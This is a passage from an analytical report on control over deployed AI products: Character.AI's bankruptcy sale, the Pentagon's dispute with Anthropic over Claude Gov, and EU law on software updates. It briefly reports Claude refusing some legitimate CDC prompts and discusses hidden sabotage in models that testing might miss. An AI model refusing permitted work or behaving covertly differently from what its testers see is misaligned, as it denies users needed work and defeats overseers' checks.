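The company's privacy statement had warned since 2007 that it might sell customers' information along with the business. Elsewhere on its website, the company assured people that they controlled their genetic data. The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, counted those assurances among the company's privacy promises and could not say for certain whether the sale was consistent with them.

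Richards recommended asking every customer for express consent before the transfer. Failing that, the buyer could take the data but not use a customer's data until that customer agreed. The option he liked least, which he thought would protect people much less, was to tell customers about the sale and remind them that they could delete their data. The judge approved a sale on terms close to that last option. Customers would get an email about their deletion rights at least two days before the sale closed.

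Still, customers got substantial protections in writing. The buyer, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's cofounder, agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, including the right to delete an account. It also accepted limits on reselling the business, promised not to share personal information with insurers, and planned an independent privacy board. More than 30 states objected at first, but many dropped their opposition before the hearing ended.

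The judge also considered whether bankruptcy lets a company ignore state privacy laws. The Bankruptcy Code doesn't settle this for businesses run for profit, and he read earlier cases as requiring them to comply. That reasoning would help the states in the Character.AI case, though a Missouri bankruptcy court can't bind a Delaware one. It also has a large gap, because the state laws on transfers don't apply if no data leaves the company. Under 23andMe's fallback plan, the buyer would have avoided those laws by taking over the company itself instead of its assets, even though customers would have seen no difference.

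About 1.9 million people, roughly one in eight customers, deleted their 23andMe accounts during the bankruptcy. Most already had their results, so they lost little. Someone attached to a Character.AI companion would find deletion much harder. It destroys the history that the relationship rests on, which makes the right to delete least useful to the people who have confided the most.

### What the attorneys general want

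The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia object to the sale of the Character.AI app. The sale would include data from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Besides the chats, the company would hand over IP addresses, location data and the risk scores it had assigned to users it flagged. Duncan (2026) wrote for Oregon's attorney general in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the buyer would have no duty to honor requests to delete any of this.

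The states argue that their laws forbid selling users' personal information, especially chats that people wrote as minors. They also argue that nobody can take over the platform without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion chatbot laws require. They asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder, or at least to keep children's conversations and other sensitive information out of the sale. He declined to reject the bidder.

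The company replied in its December 2 announcement that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer." It wrote that Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to run it, and that the data has to move too for people to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It added that accounts of users under 18, and the data associated with them, will not transfer.

The company has a point about the first part, because without the chats every adult user would log in to find a companion with no record of their past conversations. The second part gives the states much of what they asked for, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. The account of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 would transfer to the new owner with the adults' accounts. The announcement also mentions only people who are under 18 now, so a 19-year-old's account could apparently transfer with the conversations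 they had at 16. The company did not explain what it will do with the data it does not transfer.

The company's reply is weakest on what happens after the sale. It said that Smirks and Pangs "is committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the old owner, but the buyer made no such commitment in the contract signed in November. Character Technologies made promises to the buyer about user consent and age checks, but these expire when the sale closes. The contract also requires an order that moves the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and puts no duty on the buyer that it hasn't accepted. According to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, the contract template that the company issued in November contained none of the nine conditions that the states had set out for any buyer in October.

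23andMe's buyer put its privacy promises in the contract. If Smirks and Pangs intends to keep the old standards, it would lose little by doing the same, and the judge could reasonably ask why it hasn't. The states have to be careful too. Lawsuits and investigations had already scared off most bidders, and too many conditions could leave the app with no buyer, which some of the families who sued might consider the best result.

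### What the new owner can change

If the judge approves the sales in the form the company has described, its assets and obligations will be split up like this:

| What | Who gets it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| App, brand and website | Smirks and Pangs | It can redesign the app, charge more for it or close it. |
| AI models | Smirks and Pangs; Disney gets a license to some of the technology | The owner can retrain, replace or retire them. |
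| Characters | Smirks and Pangs, as part of the platform | Users keep access, for as long as the owner allows it. |
| Adults' accounts and chats | Smirks and Pangs | The contract sets no privacy rules for the new owner. |
| Accounts of users under 18 | Nobody | They stay with the old company. |
| Claims over past chats | Nobody | They stay with the old company. |
| Legal duties in running the app | Smirks and Pangs | The law applies as it would to any operator. |

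Neither the company's announcement nor Rijo's account of the signed contract mentions any duty to keep the service running for a minimum time or to leave the characters unchanged. The announcement describes uninterrupted access as the purpose of the transfer but does not guarantee it. A character consists largely of a written description that one of the company's models acts out. If the new owner switches to a cheaper model, every character on the platform will change at once, even if the owner edits none of the descriptions.

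The $24.7 million that Smirks and Pangs is paying in cash would cover about three months of the losses the company reported in October. To stop losing money, the new owner must spend less on computing, charge more, show more advertising or find another use for what it has bought. People attached to their characters could dislike any of these changes.

It may also be short of experienced people. Smirks and Pangs is taking over 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, but Disney has said it will hire most of the company's workforce, which could include many of the people who know why the safety filters work as they do. Second Sight had a similar problem when it got permission to improve the Argus II after laying off most of the staff who could have done so.

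### Control without a company, or a company without control

Moxie's owners and Character.AI's users ended up in nearly opposite positions after their providers failed. A family running OpenMoxie can refuse any change to the robot, but has to maintain it and can expect no help from Embodied. An adult on Character.AI will have nothing to install and may not notice when the service changes hands. But that person did not choose the new owner, learned its backer's name only because a judge insisted, and has no more control over the next update than over the last.

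The second outcome, in which the service survives under an unknown owner, is probably more useful for most people. Few of Character.AI's 12 million users would have set up a server, and a surviving service at least gives them time to decide whether to stay. But it is worse for people who care most about privacy, since OpenMoxie families can keep their records at home, although anything they send to a hosted model still leaves it.

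Character Technologies could not easily have done what Embodied did. A bankrupt company's managers have to get what they can for its creditors, and the models were among the few things Character Technologies had to sell. Publishing them would have given away what the buyers were paying for. It would also have released chatbots accused of harming teenagers to anyone with a powerful enough computer, without the app's filters. Letting each adult user take a copy of their own characters and conversations would have been far safer and would hardly have lowered the price. The company could have done this while it still had plenty of staff.

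## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over control of a deployed model

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, can bargain over almost anything it buys, unlike Character.AI's users, who have no such power over what a new owner does to their characters. The department still decided in early 2026 that it could not safely rely on Anthropic's Claude, partly because it feared Anthropic might alter the model or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic sued, and the government then had to explain to two federal courts how the company could do that.

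### Two restrictions and a deadline

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Military users had Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Its terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

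That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

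On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Lin heard one in San Francisco, and the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the other.

### What Anthropic could reach after delivery

Anthropic trained Claude Gov and delivered it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and it ran on other companies' cloud systems. The cloud provider and the Pentagon tested each new version before anyone used it. They gave it prompts resembling real work and compared its answers with set baselines and with what people had written. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests.

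The model's weights stayed the same once it was installed. Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or turn it off. The software included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic had to train a new model and send it through the same tests.

The Pentagon could refuse a new version of Claude and keep the old one running, so updates worked more like firmware updates for connected devices than like model changes in ChatGPT. The companies hosting Claude could presumably have switched it off, but the government's complaint was about Anthropic.

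The isolation also weakened Anthropic's position. The company could forbid mass surveillance in the contract, but had no technical means of preventing it and no direct way to detect it.

Two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in the outcome, gave this description in sworn statements. But the Pentagon controlled the systems and could have shown the court a back door if it had found one.

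### What the government conceded

The designation was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during "ongoing warfighting operations." On March 17 he told Lin's court that the company was reasonably likely to do so. A week later he filed a second declaration, in which he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risks of model updates.

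At a hearing that same day, March 24, the government conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, S&P Global reported. The government said an audit was under way. Its lawyer, Eric Hamilton, did not dispute that Anthropic lost all access once the model was installed, but he argued that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company and that Anthropic might tamper with a future update. Lin wondered why questioning a customer's plans should make anyone suspect a supplier of building in a "kill switch."

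By summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern." They also accepted that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. As of Lin's August ruling, they had not claimed that the audit found any wrongdoing.

### The case for worrying about the next version

Even without the remote switch, the government had a serious argument, because a military that relies on AI will keep needing newer models, and the supplier decides how to train them. At the D.C. Circuit's May 19 hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or the next one, because AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

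Anthropic had already refused to remove two restrictions, and the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines." A company can write a red line into its contract, train a model to refuse certain requests, or decline to sell the next version. Even a supplier acting entirely on principle could leave the military with a worse tool than it had planned for.

Models are also hard to inspect. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss one that makes the model behave differently.

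The government pointed to two incidents. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nobody suggested that Anthropic had done this on purpose. The company worked with its partners to fix the problem, but a military unit might not have time to wait for a fix.

In the other incident, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic gave the court media reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the executive's question made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation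 that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it. If a new model refuses legitimate orders, testers can reject it and keep the old one. The Pentagon can also stop buying from a company it distrusts, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

That answer works well for refusals, which ordinary testing should reveal. It works less well for hidden sabotage, though the government gave Lin no evidence that its own tests would miss such sabotage. Hidden behavior is equally hard to find whichever company trains the model.

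Only the lack of trust was specific to Anthropic, and the Pentagon's own conduct gives reason to doubt it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

### How the two courts reached opposite results

The cases produced four main rulings:

| Date (2026) | Court | Result | What it mainly turned on |
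|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | San Francisco | Suspended the government's measures | Speech, and probable breaches of the law |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Left the second designation in force | The balance of harm during a military conflict |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims | Speech, lack of notice, the first law's definition and procedure |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation | Anthropic's control over future versions |

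In March, Lin found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticizing its contracting position in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Her August ruling made that finding final. It also found that Hegseth had not given Congress the required explanation of why milder measures would not work, and that Michael had written the risk assessment, which should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

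Technical control mattered most to Lin's August finding that the Pentagon should have notified Anthropic and heard from it before acting. She reasoned that the company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to installed models. Her reading of the law did not depend on how Claude worked. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

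The second law is broader, covering "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas, joined by Rao, read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Under these definitions, Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, traces this reasoning in detail.

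Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote switch, but the majority's ruling against the company did not depend on one. The judges wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber." They rejected the speech claim because they thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views about AI regulation. They also found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, since Anthropic had later challenged the decision and lost.

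Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" to mean something deceptive, because the same list of verbs includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach." She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority was right that a customer can depend on a supplier who has no access to the customer's systems. But the majority's definition would fit almost any AI developer, since all of them train their models and most build in limits that a customer might want removed. The definition lets the government punish a supplier for having this power, but does little to reduce it.

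On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases. The second designation stays in force until a court or the Pentagon lifts it, despite Lin's rulings on the first.

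### What a frozen copy leaves unsolved

If the Pentagon had kept its copy of Claude Gov and never accepted another version, Anthropic could not have made that copy worse. But if someone had found a way to trick the model into revealing secrets, the Pentagon could not have repaired it. The Pentagon could have limited who used Claude or put filters around it while waiting for Anthropic to train a replacement.

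An old model also falls behind. The agencies that wanted Mythos hoped it would help protect their systems from cyberattacks, and control over an earlier Claude would not have given them that protection. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Lin took this as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. The reported use also supports Katsas' point, since the government was seeking the next model from a company it had just banned. Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of retired models would not help a customer that needs newer ones.

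In this respect the Pentagon resembles a pacemaker patient who declines new firmware, since only the manufacturer can write a better version.

Unlike patients, a government can try to force a supplier to keep supplying. In the February meeting Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions. He chose the designation instead, so no court has had to decide whether the act could be used that way. Compulsion would work better for a product the company already makes than for a model it has yet to train, because officials could demand a new version but would still have to trust the people who trained it.

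### How long it takes to replace a model

Trump and Hegseth allowed six months for the changeover, and the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Installing another model is the quick part. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on secure military networks, called it "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

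Most of the work of replacing Claude is outside the model itself. Staff have to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and the new model has to pass security reviews before it connects to a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months."

People also have to relearn their jobs. Experienced users knew which of Claude's answers to check. Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The people who built the most elaborate routines around Claude would lose the most.

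According to Kahn, the military used Claude much like a chatbot, to summarize intelligence, and it was not connected to weapons. On that account, a sudden shutdown would have been less dramatic than first feared. It would not have stopped a missile in flight, but it could still have hurt an operation by depriving analysts of a tool they relied on.

On February 27, within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. It accepted the Pentagon's terms at first, then added limits on surveillance after criticism from its staff and the public. Changing suppliers freed the Pentagon from Anthropic but left it relying on another company that trained the models and had views about their use. Having two approved suppliers would help more, because in a dispute with one, the military could switch to the other without waiting months for security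 reviews.

### What an ordinary subscriber has

The Pentagon had much better protection from unwanted changes than people who subscribe to a chatbot:

| | The Pentagon with Claude Gov | An ordinary chatbot subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot reach | On machines the provider controls |
| Who tests a new version for the customer | The Pentagon and the cloud company | Nobody |
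| Who decides when to switch | The Pentagon | The provider |
| Whether the provider can intervene during use | No | Yes |
| Who sets the terms | Both sides negotiate | The provider |
| Who makes fixes and new versions | Anthropic | The provider |

They are in much the same position only in the last row. Isolation and testing let the Pentagon control when its system changed, but did not enable it to produce a new model.

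Some of these protections would be expensive to offer everyone. A subscriber can't put Claude on a classified network or employ a team to test it. But a provider could let subscribers try a new version before retiring the old one, and let them choose when to switch within a set period. That would give them a small part of the Pentagon's control without having to run anything themselves.

The contract was the Pentagon's weakest protection. The Pentagon could negotiate almost every term, but the talks failed over two of them, and the agreement did not prevent a hurried replacement. The government set the six-month deadline itself, while Anthropic was offering to help with an orderly move. When a subscriber loses a model, by contrast, the provider usually sets the date and the subscriber asks for more time.

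## What European law already gives users of updated software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive, limits how a provider may change an app, a program or an online service while a consumer is under contract. EU countries have had to apply it through their own laws since January 1, 2022. It also covers many free services, because it can apply when a consumer provides personal data instead of money, for example by letting the company use the data for marketing. It does not protect business customers unless their country has chosen to include them.

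Some products instead come under a related law, the EU's directive on the sale of goods. It would apply to a talking robot like Moxie because the robot can't function without the online service sold with it.

### The updates a provider has to supply

The Directive centers on conformity, which means that a service must match the contract and have the qualities people can reasonably expect from services of its type, including continuity and security. The provider's advertising helps determine those expectations, and the service must also match any trial version the consumer used before signing up.

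Article 8 requires the provider to supply the updates that keep a service in conformity, including security updates, and to tell consumers about them. This duty lasts for the length of the contract if the consumer subscribes, or for as long as they can reasonably expect if they buy a program once. The second period is open to dispute because the law sets it by reasonable expectation.

Consumers don't have to install these updates. But someone who leaves one uninstalled for too long can't hold the provider liable for a fault caused solely by its absence, as long as the provider told them about the update and the consequences of skipping it, and gave adequate instructions. This rule is fair for software on a person's own computer, but it doesn't help users of a hosted model, who can't decline an update.

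### The changes a provider may make

A provider may also want to change a service for its own reasons. Article 19 allows this during a continuing contract on four conditions:

1. The contract permits the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The provider informs the consumer clearly.
4. If the change does more than minor harm, the provider also explains reasonably in advance what will change, when, and what the consumer can do about it, in a form they can keep, such as an email.

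The Directive's recitals, the numbered opening paragraphs that explain its purpose, list some valid reasons for a change, such as adapting to a new technical environment or a larger number of users, and then add "other important operational reasons." A well-advised company could probably fit most model changes under that last phrase. The Directive also doesn't specify how many days count as "reasonably in advance", so it is unclear whether the fifteen days' notice OpenAI gave GPT-4o's subscribers would be enough.

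The consumer's main protection is the right to end the contract free of charge if a change harms their access to the service or their use of it in more than a minor way. They have 30 days to do so from the notice or the change, whichever is later. A company can't take this right away in its terms of service.

Consumers lose this right if the provider lets them keep the service without the change, at no extra cost, and the unchanged version still conforms. A company that wants to avoid refunds therefore has a reason to keep the old version going. Luka eventually did something similar for longstanding Replika users. But consumers can't insist on the old version, and Article 19 sets no minimum period for keeping it available.

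### A companion app that swaps its model

Suppose Marta, who lives in the EU, pays €120 on January 1 for a year of a companion app. The contract lets the company change the underlying model "to improve the service or control its costs." Most evenings she talks to a character who teases her and remembers her sister's name. On June 15 the company emails her to say it will switch models on July 1 and to explain her right to cancel. After the switch, the character still remembers her sister but has become polite, careful and rather dull.

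It is hard to say whether the service still conforms. The app works, and nobody promised Marta that the companion would tease her. Her case would be stronger if the company had advertised a companion that never changes, or if the new model had lost her history with the companion. The company could reply that apps of this type routinely change models, but a companion's manner is a large part of what people pay for. Marta would have to produce evidence of a fault, perhaps by comparing old and new conversations, and the company would then have to prove that the service conformed.

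If it did conform, she can still end the contract under Article 19 if the harm was more than minor. The Directive calls for an objective assessment of this, based on the nature and purpose of the service and the main features normal for its type, so her own distress doesn't settle it. Fewer jokes from a character is probably a minor change. If a daily user no longer recognizes the character, the service seems to have lost its purpose, but a court could disagree.

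Suppose Marta wins that argument and cancels at the end of July, just within the 30 days. The company must refund the five unused months, about €50, within 14 days. If the service had also failed to conform since July 1, she would get back July's €10. She would get nothing for January to June, when she had the companion she wanted.

The refund doesn't bring the character back. If she leaves, the company may close her account, and she would lose what remained of it. She can ask for things she created in the app, such as her description of the character, as long as they have some use outside it, and data protection law gives her rights over her personal data. She could use what she recovers to try to rebuild the companion on another service, as Soulmate's users did, but it would run on a different model.

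She might do better if the company had broken the rules. If the contract had given no reason for model changes, and the new version did not conform, she could demand a repair before accepting a refund. The company could still choose how to make the repair, perhaps by rewriting the character's instructions so that it teased her again. It could also refuse a repair that was impossible or disproportionately expensive, as running a retired model for one customer probably would be.

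| What the company does | Can Marta leave under the Directive? | What happens to her companion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes a security flaw without touching the model | No | It stays the same. |
| Swaps the model lawfully, with only minor effects | No | It changes slightly. |
| Swaps the model lawfully, with more than minor harm | Yes, within 30 days | She loses the old version whether she stays or leaves. |
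| Swaps the model but lets her keep the old version free of charge | No | She keeps it for as long as the company offers it. |
| Swaps the model unlawfully, and the service no longer conforms | Yes, if the fault is not minor and the company fails to repair it | A repair might restore some of its manner. |

Few people would go to court over €50, but each country must let at least one kind of body, such as a consumer organization or a public authority, bring cases under the Directive. Such a body could ask a court whether a change of personality is minor, and the answer would matter to many people besides Marta.

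### Security fixes, with and without new features

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is more specific about how long fixes must continue. Makers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network must set a support period during which they deal with security flaws. This period must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and buyers must be able to see the month and year it ends. Section 524B, the American law on medical devices, sets no minimum support period.

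Automatic security updates must be on by default where they suit the product, and users must be able to opt out easily or postpone them. This addresses much of what went wrong with the pacemaker update, because people who do nothing get the fix and those who object can refuse it.

Makers must also issue security updates separately from new features "where technically feasible." For medical devices, the FDA only recommends this. If a company bundles the two, people who dislike redesigns may stop updating and remain exposed to security flaws. A companion app company could easily fix a flaw in its login page without changing anyone's AI character. If the fix required retraining the model, the company could argue that separation was not feasible.

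Another rule in the Act weakens this protection. A maker that has released a substantially modified version of its software is allowed to fix flaws only in the latest version, as long as users can move to that version without paying for it or for adapting their equipment. Someone who stays on an older version for its features may therefore get no more security fixes.

The Act covers hosted services as "remote data processing" only if the product's maker designed the software, or had someone design it on its behalf, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act's example is a mobile app that relies on a database provided through its maker's own service. The Act would therefore cover the company's own servers that Marta's phone app relies on. If the app sent her messages to a model that another company had developed independently, the Act probably wouldn't cover that model,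 even though it largely determines how the character behaves.

Medical devices are excluded because the EU's medical device regulations already cover their security. This avoids overlapping requirements, but it also means the five-year minimum doesn't apply to implants.

As of December 2026, users have few of these protections. Since September 11, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, sending a first warning within 24 hours. This duty covers products already on the market. The duties on support periods, automatic updates and separate fixes start on December 11, 2027, and won't cover products sold before then unless the maker substantially modifies them. Section 524B leaves a similar gap for older products.

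Even in 2028, the Act would not help Marta with her main complaint, since a dull personality is not a security flaw.

### Modification and recall under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must assess a system against the Act's requirements before selling it. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a later change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

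If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. This rule resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. Anyone who makes a substantial modification, including a customer, takes on the provider's legal duties. An employer that retrains a hiring tool may therefore become responsible for the tool's compliance.

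A provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, whichever is appropriate. In the Act, withdrawal means stopping a system from reaching new customers, while recall means taking it back from existing ones or disabling it. A provider can recall a hosted model by switching it off. It must tell distributors and the organizations using the system, but it does not have to tell the people those organizations serve or offer a substitute.

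The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The dates that bind providers depend on that amendment. They make little difference to Marta, because a companion app that only exchanges text is probably not high-risk.

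### New proposals on companions

Two proposals from autumn 2026 deal with companions more directly. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), Article 17 of the proposal recognizes that certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, and mainly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt their businesses. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that people would still have to protect themselves from products designed to hold their attention.

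An off switch would at least let users stop a companion's pleas to keep talking and restore them if they missed them, a kind of control users rarely have. The proposal would also make it easier to leave. Companies would have to let subscribers cancel online and reach a human, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). But the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

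The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on September 17, would cover companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies." Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for harm that may only emerge over time.

If the KIDS Act becomes law, companies may have to change characters that people already talk to. A company that can't reliably tell who is a minor may change them for some adults too. It is unclear whether those adults could then leave under Article 19, because that right covers only changes beyond what conformity requires, and conformity depends partly on existing law. A company could argue that the new law required the change and that it therefore owes no refunds.

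## Proposals for dividing update authority

Under EU consumer law, Marta can get about €50 back when her companion changes, but only if the company still exists, and she can't get the old character back. Researchers and users have suggested several ways to give people more than a refund. A few have working precedents in other industries. Others are only a sentence or two in a list of recommendations, and hardly anyone has tried them on an AI product.

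| Proposal | Power it would move | Who would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice, with old and new versions running together | Refusing a change for a while | Users |
| Version pinning, except for dangerous models | Refusing a change for longer | Users |
| Change plans published in advance | Issuing changes, within limits | The provider keeps it, but an outsider can enforce the limits |
| Export of memories and characters | Keeping part of the system | Users |
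| Escrow of code, weights and keys | Running the system without the provider | A custodian or new operator |
| Bonds, insurance or reserves | None directly, but they pay for somebody to use the others | Whoever winds down the service |
| An administrator after insolvency | Running, changing and withdrawing the system | A manager with a duty to users |

### Longer notice, with both versions running

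Programmers already have a routine for retiring software interfaces. Yasmin and colleagues, whose research Wu cites, recommend that a company first mark an interface as deprecated, meaning planned for removal, and remove it only after warning developers and telling them about alternatives. For a chatbot, the company would run the old and new models side by side for a fixed period, and each user would choose when to switch. In 11.6% of the Keep4o posts that contained a demand, users asked for fair treatment of this kind, such as reasonable notice or an adequate replacement. That is more than three times the share in which they asked for long-term preservation.

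An overlap costs less than running two full services, because people mostly split their conversations between the models rather than having twice as many. But the provider has to keep machines ready for both models and test safety fixes on both.

The main objection is that people attached to the old model still lose it eventually. Poonsiriwong and colleagues would rather have providers plan a companion's ending from the start, which they say no major companion platform has done. One of their mock-ups is a cloud-shaped companion with a limited lifespan that users know about from the first day. This might spare people some false hope, although a company that depends on subscriptions has little reason to sell a companion designed to end.

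### Keeping an old version unless it is dangerous

A right to stay on a version needs an exception for dangerous versions. Without one, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update within days. It is hard to settle who should judge whether a version is dangerous. If the provider alone decides, it can use the exception to withdraw any old model that becomes inconvenient.

One proposal would let the provider withdraw a version immediately but require it to show its evidence for doing so to an outside reviewer within, say, two weeks. If the reviewer wasn't persuaded, the provider would have to restore the version for the rest of the promised period. That period would still have to end, because every pinned version needs machines and security fixes.

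Going back to an old version raises a different worry. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest that people who can reset a companion to an earlier state may do so after every disagreement and never practice reconciling. They present this, like most of the paper, as a hypothesis. It is also a stronger argument against resetting a companion's memories than against keeping its old model.

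Chatbot providers could also borrow the FDA's practice of approving changes in advance. A company that offers AI companions might publish one list of changes it can make at any time, such as blocking a new way around its filters, and another of changes that need notice and a test, such as altering memory or tone. Wu argues that users' experience should count in such tests, because users know how they use a model, which the provider often doesn't. Volunteers could try a new version for a week, and the company could hold it back if too many no longer recognized their companion. The plan would give users little protection unless a contract or consumer law made it binding.

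### Taking a companion elsewhere

Knox and colleagues also recommend storing companions in formats that other services can read. A useful export would contain the character's description, saved memories, conversations and settings. Such exports would give users some bargaining power. Engels, another researcher Wu cites, argues that people who can't take their data with them are in a weak position when a service changes or raises its prices.

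An export can't include the model that played the character, and the user may not own the character. Other users wrote many of the characters on Character.AI, and some came from films. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Disney demanded in 2025 that the company stop using its characters. A provider could reasonably limit exports to a user's own characters and conversations.

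Knox and colleagues worry that a criminal might copy somebody's companion and threaten to torture the copy. A more plausible risk is that a blackmailer could use a stolen file of intimate conversations, even without the companion. Exports therefore need at least a password and a warning. Even with these problems, export probably offers the most benefit for the effort of all the proposals, because it is easy to build.

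### What researchers propose for implants

Researchers who study implants have thought harder about what a maker owes people when it stops supporting a product, though only recently. Michael Okun's group reviewed 734 articles on neurological devices and found only seven relevant to abandonment, according to *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. The group then worked with patients, companies and others to define abandonment, which includes failing to meet reasonable responsibilities for medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labeled lifetime. AI products have no labeled lifetime, but a provider could publish one so that everyone knows the date those responsibilities end.

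The bioethicist Joseph Fins goes further, arguing that whoever puts an implant in a trial participant has a duty to provide and pay for their continuing care. *The ethics of explantation* contrasts this principle with a trial of brain stimulation for depression, in which some participants improved and wanted to keep the implant but could do so only if they or a charity paid. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that health insurers can refuse to cover upkeep because the device is still experimental. *Consent in flux* summarizes interviews with 44 researchers and participants, which found no clear standard even for whether people should keep an implant when a trial ends.

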